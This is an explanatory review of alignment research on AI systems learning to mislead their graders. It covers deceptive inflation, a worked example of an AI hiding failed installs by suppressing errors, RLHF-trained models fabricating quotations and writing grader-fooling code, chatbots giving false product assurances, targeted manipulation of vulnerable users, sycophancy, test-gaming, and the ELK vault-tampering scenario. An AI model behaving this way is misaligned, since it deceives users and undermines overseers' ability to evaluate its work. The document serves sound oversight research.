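The AI sees the states, but the grader sees only an observation, O(s), such as a video or a log file. Different runs can produce the same observation. The grader therefore has a belief, B(s′ | o), which is the probability they give to run s′ after seeing observation o. A run looks as good as the average value of the runs that the grader thinks might have happened:

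G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 points and a miss is worth nothing. A grader who is 90% sure that a video shows a grasp will value the video at 9 points, even if the robot missed.

The grader compares pairs of observations and prefers one with a probability that depends on the difference in how good they look, using the same curve as reward models. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF recovers G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. It then trains the AI to maximize J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the policy's runs. J_obs and J correspond to approval and quality in Skalse's definition of reward hacking.

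J_obs is a perfect proxy for human judgment if "human judgment" means the grader's actual verdict. In the comments on the LessWrong post *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed with a reader that "we'd still be doomed" even if we knew in advance exactly how good every observation looks to the grader.

The model's assumptions mostly favor RLHF. Real people do not calculate expected values over every possible run, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. The model also leaves out AI systems that describe their own results to the grader, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports gains.

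### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A grader can overestimate or underestimate how good a run is. The overestimation error, E⁺(s), is the amount by which run s looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. The underestimation error, E⁻(s), is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of policy π.

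Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy, π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The grader overestimates the policy's work more, and the policy looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The grader underestimates the policy's work less, but the policy is actually worse.

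Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since informing the grader is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarize last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed about it, but with no time to discuss what to do next.

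Neither definition includes intent. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet this definition merely because training rewarded the outputs that produced false beliefs.

The main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same events always look the same. Suppose a policy π* is truly optimal but does not look best, and another policy π_obs looks best but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

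The proof is short. On any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ minus E⁻ is simply the difference between how good the run looks and how good it is. Averaging over runs gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side increases and the left side must too. That requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. A rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen, and a fall in E⁻ is overjustification, because J has also fallen. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this result as an inequality in which the grader's error must shift in the policy's favor by at least as much as the true value lost.

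The argument applies wherever the grader's beliefs come from, so it also covers a grader who sees everything and misunderstands it. In the example of the hundred questions, the grader is confidently wrong about 30. When the AI switches from honest answers to imitating the grader, the wrong answers that the grader accepts rise from 5 to 30, and the right answers that the grader rejects fall from 25 to 0. Imitation also gets fewer answers right, so it meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Both terms classify changes in the grader's errors, and their ordinary meanings can mislead, since the imitator does nothing that people would normally call justifying itself.

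Training may even produce work that is better than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can take action a, b, c or d, and the grader cannot tell a from b or c from d. Action a is the best, c is decent, d is slightly worse than c, and b is a disaster. Action d also occasionally turns into b. Ordinary training selects c because the grader cannot tell whether a is actually b. The grader slightly underrates c because it might have been d, so an audit would find the AI's work better than the grader thought but would not reveal that a was available.

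### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main worked example, an AI installs software and a grader reads the log. The AI first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

The AI can also try to install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages. The log then shows a success but not a failure. The user would rather know about failures, so a hidden failure subtracts an additional r points.

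A log that reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA has two possible explanations. The AI may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1 point, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability that the grader gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth

1 − p_H(5 + r).

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and the grader knows it. When the installation succeeds, hiding errors makes no difference to how good the run looks. Hiding therefore earns more reward than showing errors if 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which simplifies to

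p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A grader who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still reward hiding the failure more than reporting it in an honest error message, because there is a 20% chance that the AI merely stopped. The threshold falls if the user cares more about hidden failures, reaching one half at r = 5.

The table shows the average values for r = 1 when the installation succeeds half the time.

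| After installing the drivers, the AI | True value | Looks worth if p_H = 0.5 | Looks worth if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With p_H = 0.5, training selects the hiding policy. This is deceptive inflation, since the grader overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average but does not overestimate the honest one. With p_H = 0.9, training selects the honest policy, which is also the best one.

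More suspicion does not always help, however. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Trying it and showing any errors is then worth −2.5 points on average, so the AI should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But a grader with p_H = 0.9 values stopping at −4.4, so training selects the attempt with visible errors. The result is overjustification, in which the AI runs an installation that will probably fail, in effect to show that it is not hiding a failure.

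A less suspicious grader would not solve this. Hiding errors always looks better to the grader than stopping, because it leaves the same silent log when it fails and a visible success when it works. If the chance of success is between zero and one third, stopping is the best choice, but no value of p_H leads training to select it.

### Needless proof of success

In the paper's second example, the AI installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy successfully adds 5 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation looks the same in the log as stopping after Python. The AI can ask for a verbose log, which proves that the installation succeeded, but the user does not want to read it, and asking for it subtracts r points.

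Suppose again that r = 1 and that the installation succeeds half the time. Not counting the value of installing Python, the default installation is worth 2 points on average, the verbose one 1.5 and stopping 0. Let p_D be the probability the grader assigns to a silent success when it sees nothing about NumPy. Stopping then looks worth 5p_D to the grader. If p_D is above 0.3, this beats the 1.5 points for the verbose installation, and training selects an AI that doesn't install NumPy but gets credit for installing it. If p_D is below 0.3, training selects the verbose installation.

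Training never selects the default installation, which is the best option, whatever the value of p_D. The default installation leaves a silent log when it succeeds, just as stopping does, and a visible error when it fails, so stopping always looks better to the grader. Training produces deceptive inflation if the grader is trusting and overjustification if the grader is distrustful.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds with a simulated grader. For a range of beliefs and penalties, they fitted rewards to the grader's choices and then found the best policy for those rewards. The results matched the theory in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases. This confirms the calculations but does not show that real graders behave like the simulated one.

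In another of their examples, no way of scoring observations leads to good behavior. The AI can choose a, b or c. Actions b and c look the same, but c is the best choice, even though it occasionally turns into a. If the grader prefers the look of b and c, training selects b because it produces that look every time. If the grader prefers the look of a, training selects a. If the grader likes both looks equally, all three actions score the same, so training doesn't favor c.

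### When the developer knows what the grader believes

So far, the developer has treated the grader's verdicts as judgments of what really happened. A more careful developer would reason that the grader approved of what they *thought* had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this to the robot hand. If the developer knows that the grader believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the developer can then reward real grasps.

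Lang and colleagues asked how much this can achieve in the best case, where the developer knows the belief B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. They proved that the grader's choices then determine the true value function G up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of all changes G′ to the value function that could come from changing the rewards for states and that satisfy

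Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o.

Adding such a change to G does not affect the apparent value of any observation, so a grader with the altered values would make exactly the same choices, and no amount of this kind of feedback can distinguish those values from G.

The CUDA example has a dangerous ambiguity. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, and the run is worth 11 points either way. The feedback determines only the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the grader thinks each case is. If the grader thinks they are equally likely, values of 111 with suppression and −89 without it fit the feedback as well as the true values do. An AI trained on those values would suppress error messages.

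The NumPy example doesn't have this problem. A silent log there also has two explanations, but the developer can work out the value of each from other logs. Comparing a run in which the AI does nothing with one in which it fails immediately shows that a failure loses 1 point. Adding that point back to the value of a run that installed Python but failed to install NumPy gives the value of stopping after Python. If the grader is 90% sure that a silent log means success and values the log 4.5 points above stopping, then a silent success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

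A grader can be uncertain about every run without leaving any ambiguity. In another example, the grader receives a signal about which of two actions the AI took, and the signal is wrong a third of the time. The actions are worth −1 and 2, but because the grader allows for the errors, the grader values the signals at 0 and 1. A developer who knows this can multiply the difference between those values by 3 to recover the true difference.

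Lang and colleagues then compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the grader's beliefs. They ran four comparisons, all with r = 1.

| Task and chance of success | Grader's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF selects | Belief-aware RLHF selects | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hiding errors | Hiding errors | Showing errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Showing errors | Stopping | Stopping |
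| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stopping | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Verbose installation | Default installation | Default installation |

Modeling the grader correctly led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It did not help in the first row, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. The theory also predicts ambiguity in the second row, and they regard the good result there as luck. The theory therefore supports only the two NumPy successes. In all four cases, the grader was simulated and the developer knew its beliefs exactly.

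Modeling the grader can even make things worse. Suppose actions a and b are equally bad and look the same to the grader, while c is better and easy to recognize. Ordinary RLHF correctly selects c. A developer who corrects for the grader's beliefs might infer values that fit the feedback but rate a as excellent and b as terrible, and then train the AI to do a.

Lang and colleagues proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the grader's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong value function. But the model has to be close, and different graders may believe different things about the same log.

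### A grader who knows the AI's habits

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues prove that a policy's apparent value equals its true value, J_obs(π) = J(π), when the grader is an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows exactly how the environment works and which policy the AI follows. This holds for any policy, however little the grader sees.

In the NumPy example, a silent log from an AI that always tries the default installation means that the installation succeeded, because a failure would have left an error message. The same log means that NumPy was never tried if it comes from an AI that always stops after Python. A grader who knows which AI produced the log can therefore give it 5 points in the first case and 0 in the second. The grader's average estimate for the default installation is then 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points, which matches its true value and is higher than the estimate for either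 stopping or the verbose log.

The ideal grader may still overestimate some runs and underestimate others, but these errors cancel when averaged over all the policy's runs. Even a grader who saw nothing could give correct feedback by calculating how well the policy does on average.

A gap between J_obs and J therefore arises only if the graders' beliefs about what this AI does are wrong on average. Uncertainty about what happened in a particular run is not enough. The graders of the robot hand had such wrong beliefs. If they had known that this robot always hovered in front of the object, they would have disapproved of the same video.

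Ignorance can still cause harm, because the ideal grader makes up for what it doesn't know about each run with complete knowledge of the AI and its environment, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. The graders watched the video to find out what the robot did, and they would not have needed it if they had already known the robot's habits.

A grader can also admit uncertainty but assign the wrong probabilities. In the hundred-question example, the grader who admits ignorance gives half a point for every answer to the 30 hard questions. A grader who can't answer them either, but knows that the honest AI gets 25 of them right, could give 25/30 of a point for each of its answers and half a point for each answer from an AI that flips coins. The honest AI would then earn more. But somebody would have to find out how often the AI is right about questions that no grader can answer.

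The exception is also hard to build into ordinary RLHF. A reward model that scores logs gives identical logs the same score, but the ideal grader's score also depends on which version of the AI produced the log, and training keeps changing the AI. A grader who had correctly learned that silence usually means success could become wrong as training made the AI stop more often.

### Beliefs about features

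Lang and Forré replace sequences of events with features, the high-level properties a person cares about, because real people do not assign probabilities to every sequence that could have produced a log. Their model specifies how strongly each feature is present in a run and how strongly the grader believes it is present. The value of a run is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the grader likes that feature.

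The model covers graders who have all the evidence and still miss something. In one example, a grader reads blocks of code in full and judges them on four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid block contains a vulnerability that the grader fails to notice. If the grader never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a value function that rewards them fits the feedback as well as one that penalizes them.

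The ambiguity disappears if the grader notices a vulnerability in just one other block. Suppose the grader gives 1 point to the valid block with the unnoticed vulnerability and −4 to a similar block whose vulnerability they notice. The developer can infer that the grader deducts 5 points for a vulnerability, and subtract 5 points from the first block's score even though the grader still thinks that block is fine.

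Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true feature strengths of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature strengths that the grader believes they have seen. The grader can misjudge some runs, but must at least sometimes notice each kind of flaw that could occur. If no human would ever recognize a certain flaw, the condition is not met unless the developer has other information about how people would value that flaw.

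The correction also requires someone to know that the first block has a vulnerability. The grader supplies the judgment that vulnerabilities are bad, and the belief model has to supply the fact. Lang and Forré propose getting such facts from the internal activations of a capable AI model, which often represent human concepts in a simple form. Their proposal has two steps:

1. Give what the grader saw to a version of the model that shares the grader's blind spots, and fit a linear function from its activations to the grader's scores.
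2. Apply the same function to the activations of the full-strength model as it reads a complete record of the run, and use the result as the reward.

If the model represents vulnerabilities the same way in both steps, the penalty learned from the ones the grader noticed will also apply to the ones the grader missed. The developer does not need to describe the grader's features exactly, as long as the model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true features allow. Lang and Forré call this a covering model.

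The paper contains no experiments and acknowledges that the blind spots are the most speculative part. It suggests telling the model to think like a typical evaluator, finetuning the model, or using a version from earlier in its training. But a model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally, and the first step would then attach the grader's mistakes to the wrong features.

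The proposal is simpler when the grader lacks only information and could understand it if given it. The same model can then do both steps. For the robot hand, the model would learn from the video the graders saw and then assign rewards using the full state of the simulation. In ordinary RLHF, as Lang and colleagues model it, the reward model receives the full record from the start, so it learns to associate approval with the hand's actual position in front of the object.

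For harder work, the full-strength model must recognize features that people cannot, such as whether an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture is correct. Lang and Forré assume it will be capable enough to do so. Even if it is, the problem of imitating the grader's misunderstandings remains.

Li and colleagues object that methods based on graders' beliefs need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. This is a fair criticism of the original method. Lang and Forré designed their proposal to avoid the problem, but nobody can tell from theory alone whether it does. Li and colleagues instead train a second AI to read the full record and report deception, while a separate verifier checks its reports. Their approach relies on the verifier to recognize a valid report, and doesn't use the grader's beliefs to infer what the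 grader would have wanted.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses a mistake that the original model leaves out. A person may fully see and understand an AI's advice and still mispredict what will happen when they follow it. The value of the advice then depends on events after the conversation, which the grader could not have learned about from any record of the conversation.

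## Experiments in which trained models mislead their graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real graders rather than the idealized ones Lang and colleagues studied. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it to, so they compared people's verdicts on models before and after RLHF.

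### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

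Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, graders usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem.

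The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Graders earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging. They judged both models on 250 questions in each setup.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a great deal.

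| | Reading, rewarded by task verdicts | Reading, rewarded by Chatbot Arena preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that graders approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change. In the first column, graders ended up wrong more than half the time. The programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. Graders made many of the new mistakes with confidence. In the reading task, they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, though in programming the increase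 was mainly at 75%.

Both reading models made up evidence. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, picked real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and kept its argument consistent.

The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that graders wrote, even though the graders wrote them after training. They were also harder to read, had more complicated logic, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that graders looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%. The graders easily found the error in the original model's program but missed the errors in the trained model's.

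### Which remedies would have worked

These graders could in principle have found the right answers. Most people can read 5,000 tokens in about 15 minutes, and other people had already established the answers while working without a time limit. The experiment therefore shows that training can select for outputs that exploit graders' errors, including errors that more time might have corrected, but not what happens when no human could know the answer.

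A reward model that copied the graders more closely would probably not have helped with programming. The two-test reward correlated with the graders' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between graders. The verdicts correlated with correctness at only 0.49, so a closer copy would have learned to approve the programs that fooled the graders. Wen and colleagues did not test this, and they did not vary the time limits or the graders' expertise.

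The researchers also retrained the models, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test, and had graders judge a sample of 160 questions. The models became more accurate, and graders' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had after ordinary training. The imperfect reward therefore caused much of the failure. But this remedy was possible only because people had already worked out the answers and written thorough tests.

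### The story the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the stories. They received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model in training was given only the first part of each story, and in 86% to 88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question.

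Most of the time, neither the AI nor the reward model could have known the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter on about 98% of questions. The reading task therefore mostly shows an AI learning to argue well for a guess, which makes it a poor example of an AI that knows more than its judge.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena preferences and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model that could take in a whole story, and they also told it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and its reward rose too. When they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

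The full story made a large difference to accuracy, but the newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop accuracy from falling. The rerun is also an imperfect test of whether a better-informed judge would help, because the AI and the judge both received the missing information. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human graders.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), included a reply from the original researchers. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many developers also have to cut long texts. Their paper had mentioned neither choice. Even if the choices were deliberate, the reading results are weak evidence about what happens when the reward model receives the text, which a developer would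 normally supply if possible.

The programming results are stronger. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But Chandna and colleagues wrote in the earlier version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

The *RLHS* experiments tested more directly whether better-informed graders would help. A chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. It had a table of the products' features that the customers could not see, so they had to ask about the feature they needed, such as 8K resolution.

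A larger language model played the customer during training. In the ordinary version, it rated the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. Its satisfaction ratings rose as training went on, but the value of its purchases fell. In the other version, it rated the chatbot only after a simulation showed whether the purchase had met the requirement.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it did, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest. Buying nothing scored 0.

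| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so even a perfect model of their immediate ratings could hardly have distinguished the two. The researchers did not test whether more time to think about the conversation would have helped, but it probably would not have helped much, because the missing facts were in a table that the customers could not see. Telling the grader the outcome did remove much of the failure.

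The simulated outcomes do not have to be perfectly accurate. A customer who has to predict the outcome relies on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making the product sound better. The chatbot cannot influence a simulator that never sees the conversation, so the simulator's mistakes do not reward exaggeration. The method reduces both the grader's ignorance and the chatbot's influence over the grader's beliefs, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The method also needs outcomes that reveal the relevant fact. A buyer will notice that a television lacks 8K resolution, but many errors in a safety assessment have no visible consequence before deployment.

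Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what chatbots had learned from training on immediate ratings. They varied the information a chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the chatbot claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterward. When the table did not specify whether the product had the feature, these false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

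In the first case, the chatbot had information that the customer lacked, as the missing-knowledge explanation requires. In the second, neither knew, but training still taught the chatbot to sound certain. Giving the grader everything the chatbot knew would at least show that the chatbot's assurance had no basis.

Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the features and treated the probability they gave each answer as their belief. Training weakened the link between these beliefs and what the models told customers. The researchers concluded that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the models could still use the information in the table, but weaker evidence of what they believed while talking to a customer, because a model may answer a customer's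 question differently.

Besides outright falsehoods, the chatbots made more statements after training that were true but misleading, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A grader who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss these. Holding other kinds of misleading language constant, Liang and colleagues estimated that such statements reduced the value of customers' decisions by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 points afterward.

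### Approval from users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others. Even if most graders are well informed, a developer could therefore train a model that misleads the rest, and a check on average users might not detect it.

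A more familiar problem is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

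According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

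Predicting users' ratings more accurately would not have exposed the problem, because users reacted favorably. Returning to the older version removed the behavior, but it reversed several changes at once, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI gave no figures for their contribution and did not report testing whether users would have rated the model differently if they had spent longer with it or known more about the subjects they discussed.

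Sycophancy appears in more than one release. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. The test used finished models, so its results cannot show how much of the behavior came from training on approval.

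The evidence on whether people reward sycophancy is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more, both to perform well and to act with integrity. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of the same model: one objective, two sycophantic and one unmodified. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing back, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

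About 400 people then used one of the assistants to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the unmodified one. They also did not rate the factual answers used to measure accuracy, so they may have disliked the objective assistant's manner rather than its accuracy. A developer might be able to change its manner without making it less accurate. Naveed and Fain did not train a model on these ratings.

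The comparisons that developers use for training show a weaker preference for agreement than these results might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A small bias can still matter because training can amplify it, but it does not mean that human feedback always teaches flattery.

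### Passing a test and being right

A model could mislead its graders without representing the difference between what they approve and what is correct, if training only reinforced whatever passed. Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for signs that models represent this difference in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, published in June 2026. They trained seven open-weight models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an automated evaluator with known gaps. A complete evaluator, which the models did not train on, measured whether the programs were correct.

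In the main experiment, the share of tests passed on the limited evaluator rose to 86%, while the share passed on the complete evaluator peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. As training went on, the researchers measured whether the model could tell if a program solved the problem, predict whether the limited evaluator would accept it, and explain how a wrong program could pass. To do this, they read the model's reasoning, asked it questions about a fixed set of programs, and looked for corresponding patterns in its internal activations. AI judges scored the reasoning and answers, and people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 92% of them.

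On the direct questions, the three abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training. Frequent cheating began only around step 164. But the first ability was unreliable for a long time. At step 40, the model's reasoning still defended 82% of a set of wrong but passing programs as correct. By step 200, it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The model's reasoning also revealed less than its answers to direct questions, especially about how wrong programs could pass.

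The model also seems to have used this information. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the corresponding patterns in its activations, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. They do not consider this a clean fix, because it also suppressed some honest programs and led to more ordinary failures.

Switching the reward to the complete evaluator partway through training was more effective, reducing cheating from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But it did not remove the ability behind the cheating. The model did about as well as before on the direct questions, and frequent cheating returned in 22 steps when the researchers brought back the limited evaluator.

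These findings are evidence that a model can learn where its evaluator errs, at least when the evaluator is a program that makes the same mistakes every time. They are weaker evidence about human graders, whose beliefs vary and whose mistakes may be harder to learn from rewards. The model could also tell whether many of the programs were correct, which it may not be able to do with harder questions. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ outside coding or with other kinds of evaluator.

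Wen and colleagues looked for signs of error inside their own trained programming model. They adapted a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own model it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, or it may have done so in a form the method could not detect.

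## Eliciting latent knowledge: the diamond in the vault

In most of these experiments, someone could have found the right answer by spending more time or looking at the right table. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to describe a case in which no person can tell what happened, although an AI's own predictions depend on it. It then goes through a long series of proposed solutions, each with a reason it could fail. Several of the proposals amount to giving the AI a better human grader, so the argument bears directly on whether a better proxy for human judgment would be enough.

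### A vault nobody can operate by hand

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It contains so many sensors and mechanical devices that the right combination of actions could defeat even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to use the devices, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a predictor. Given the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera would show if the vault took those actions. People judge samples of this predicted footage, and a reward model learns from their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage the reward model scores well.

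Graders can judge a plan without understanding it, by checking whether the predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal at the end. But the search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The footage would look perfect in either case, so even a flawless model of the graders' verdicts would predict their approval.

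More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on them, because a more capable AI might find a plan that fools all of them. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to guard against the AI that is supposed to protect the diamond. Sending a guard to look inside only adds another sensor that the AI might defeat. In the worst case, the AI could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

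### What the predictor knows

Suppose a plan lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the untouched room, and then take the diamond. Without the screen, the footage would show an empty pedestal. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond, the predictor must therefore use information about the screen, even though nothing in the predicted footage reveals that the screen is there.

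Christiano and colleagues say that, in this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge but offer criteria for clear cases. One is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the AI's predictions.

A second component, the reporter, would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A grader who got an honest "no" could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to give honest answers like this.

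The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and spot any tampering. They label the correct answers, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. The developer hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To see what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the grader each reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and an arrow shows that one fact depends on another. The network specifies how likely each fact is, given the facts it depends on. Anyone who observes some of the facts can use it to calculate the probabilities of the rest.

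The two networks may represent the world differently. The grader's network might have a single node for the diamond's location, with options such as "in the vault," "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country." The predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into the grader's terms by using them to locate the diamond and then picking the matching option.

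A human simulator works out what the grader would conclude from only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part. Suppose the grader starts out 90% sure that a plan will keep the diamond in the vault, and thinks that a missing diamond would still appear on camera 1% of the time. After seeing a diamond in the footage, the grader should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9%, sure that it is there. The human simulator reports that figure, while the direct translator reports the predictor's own estimate, which might be 2%.

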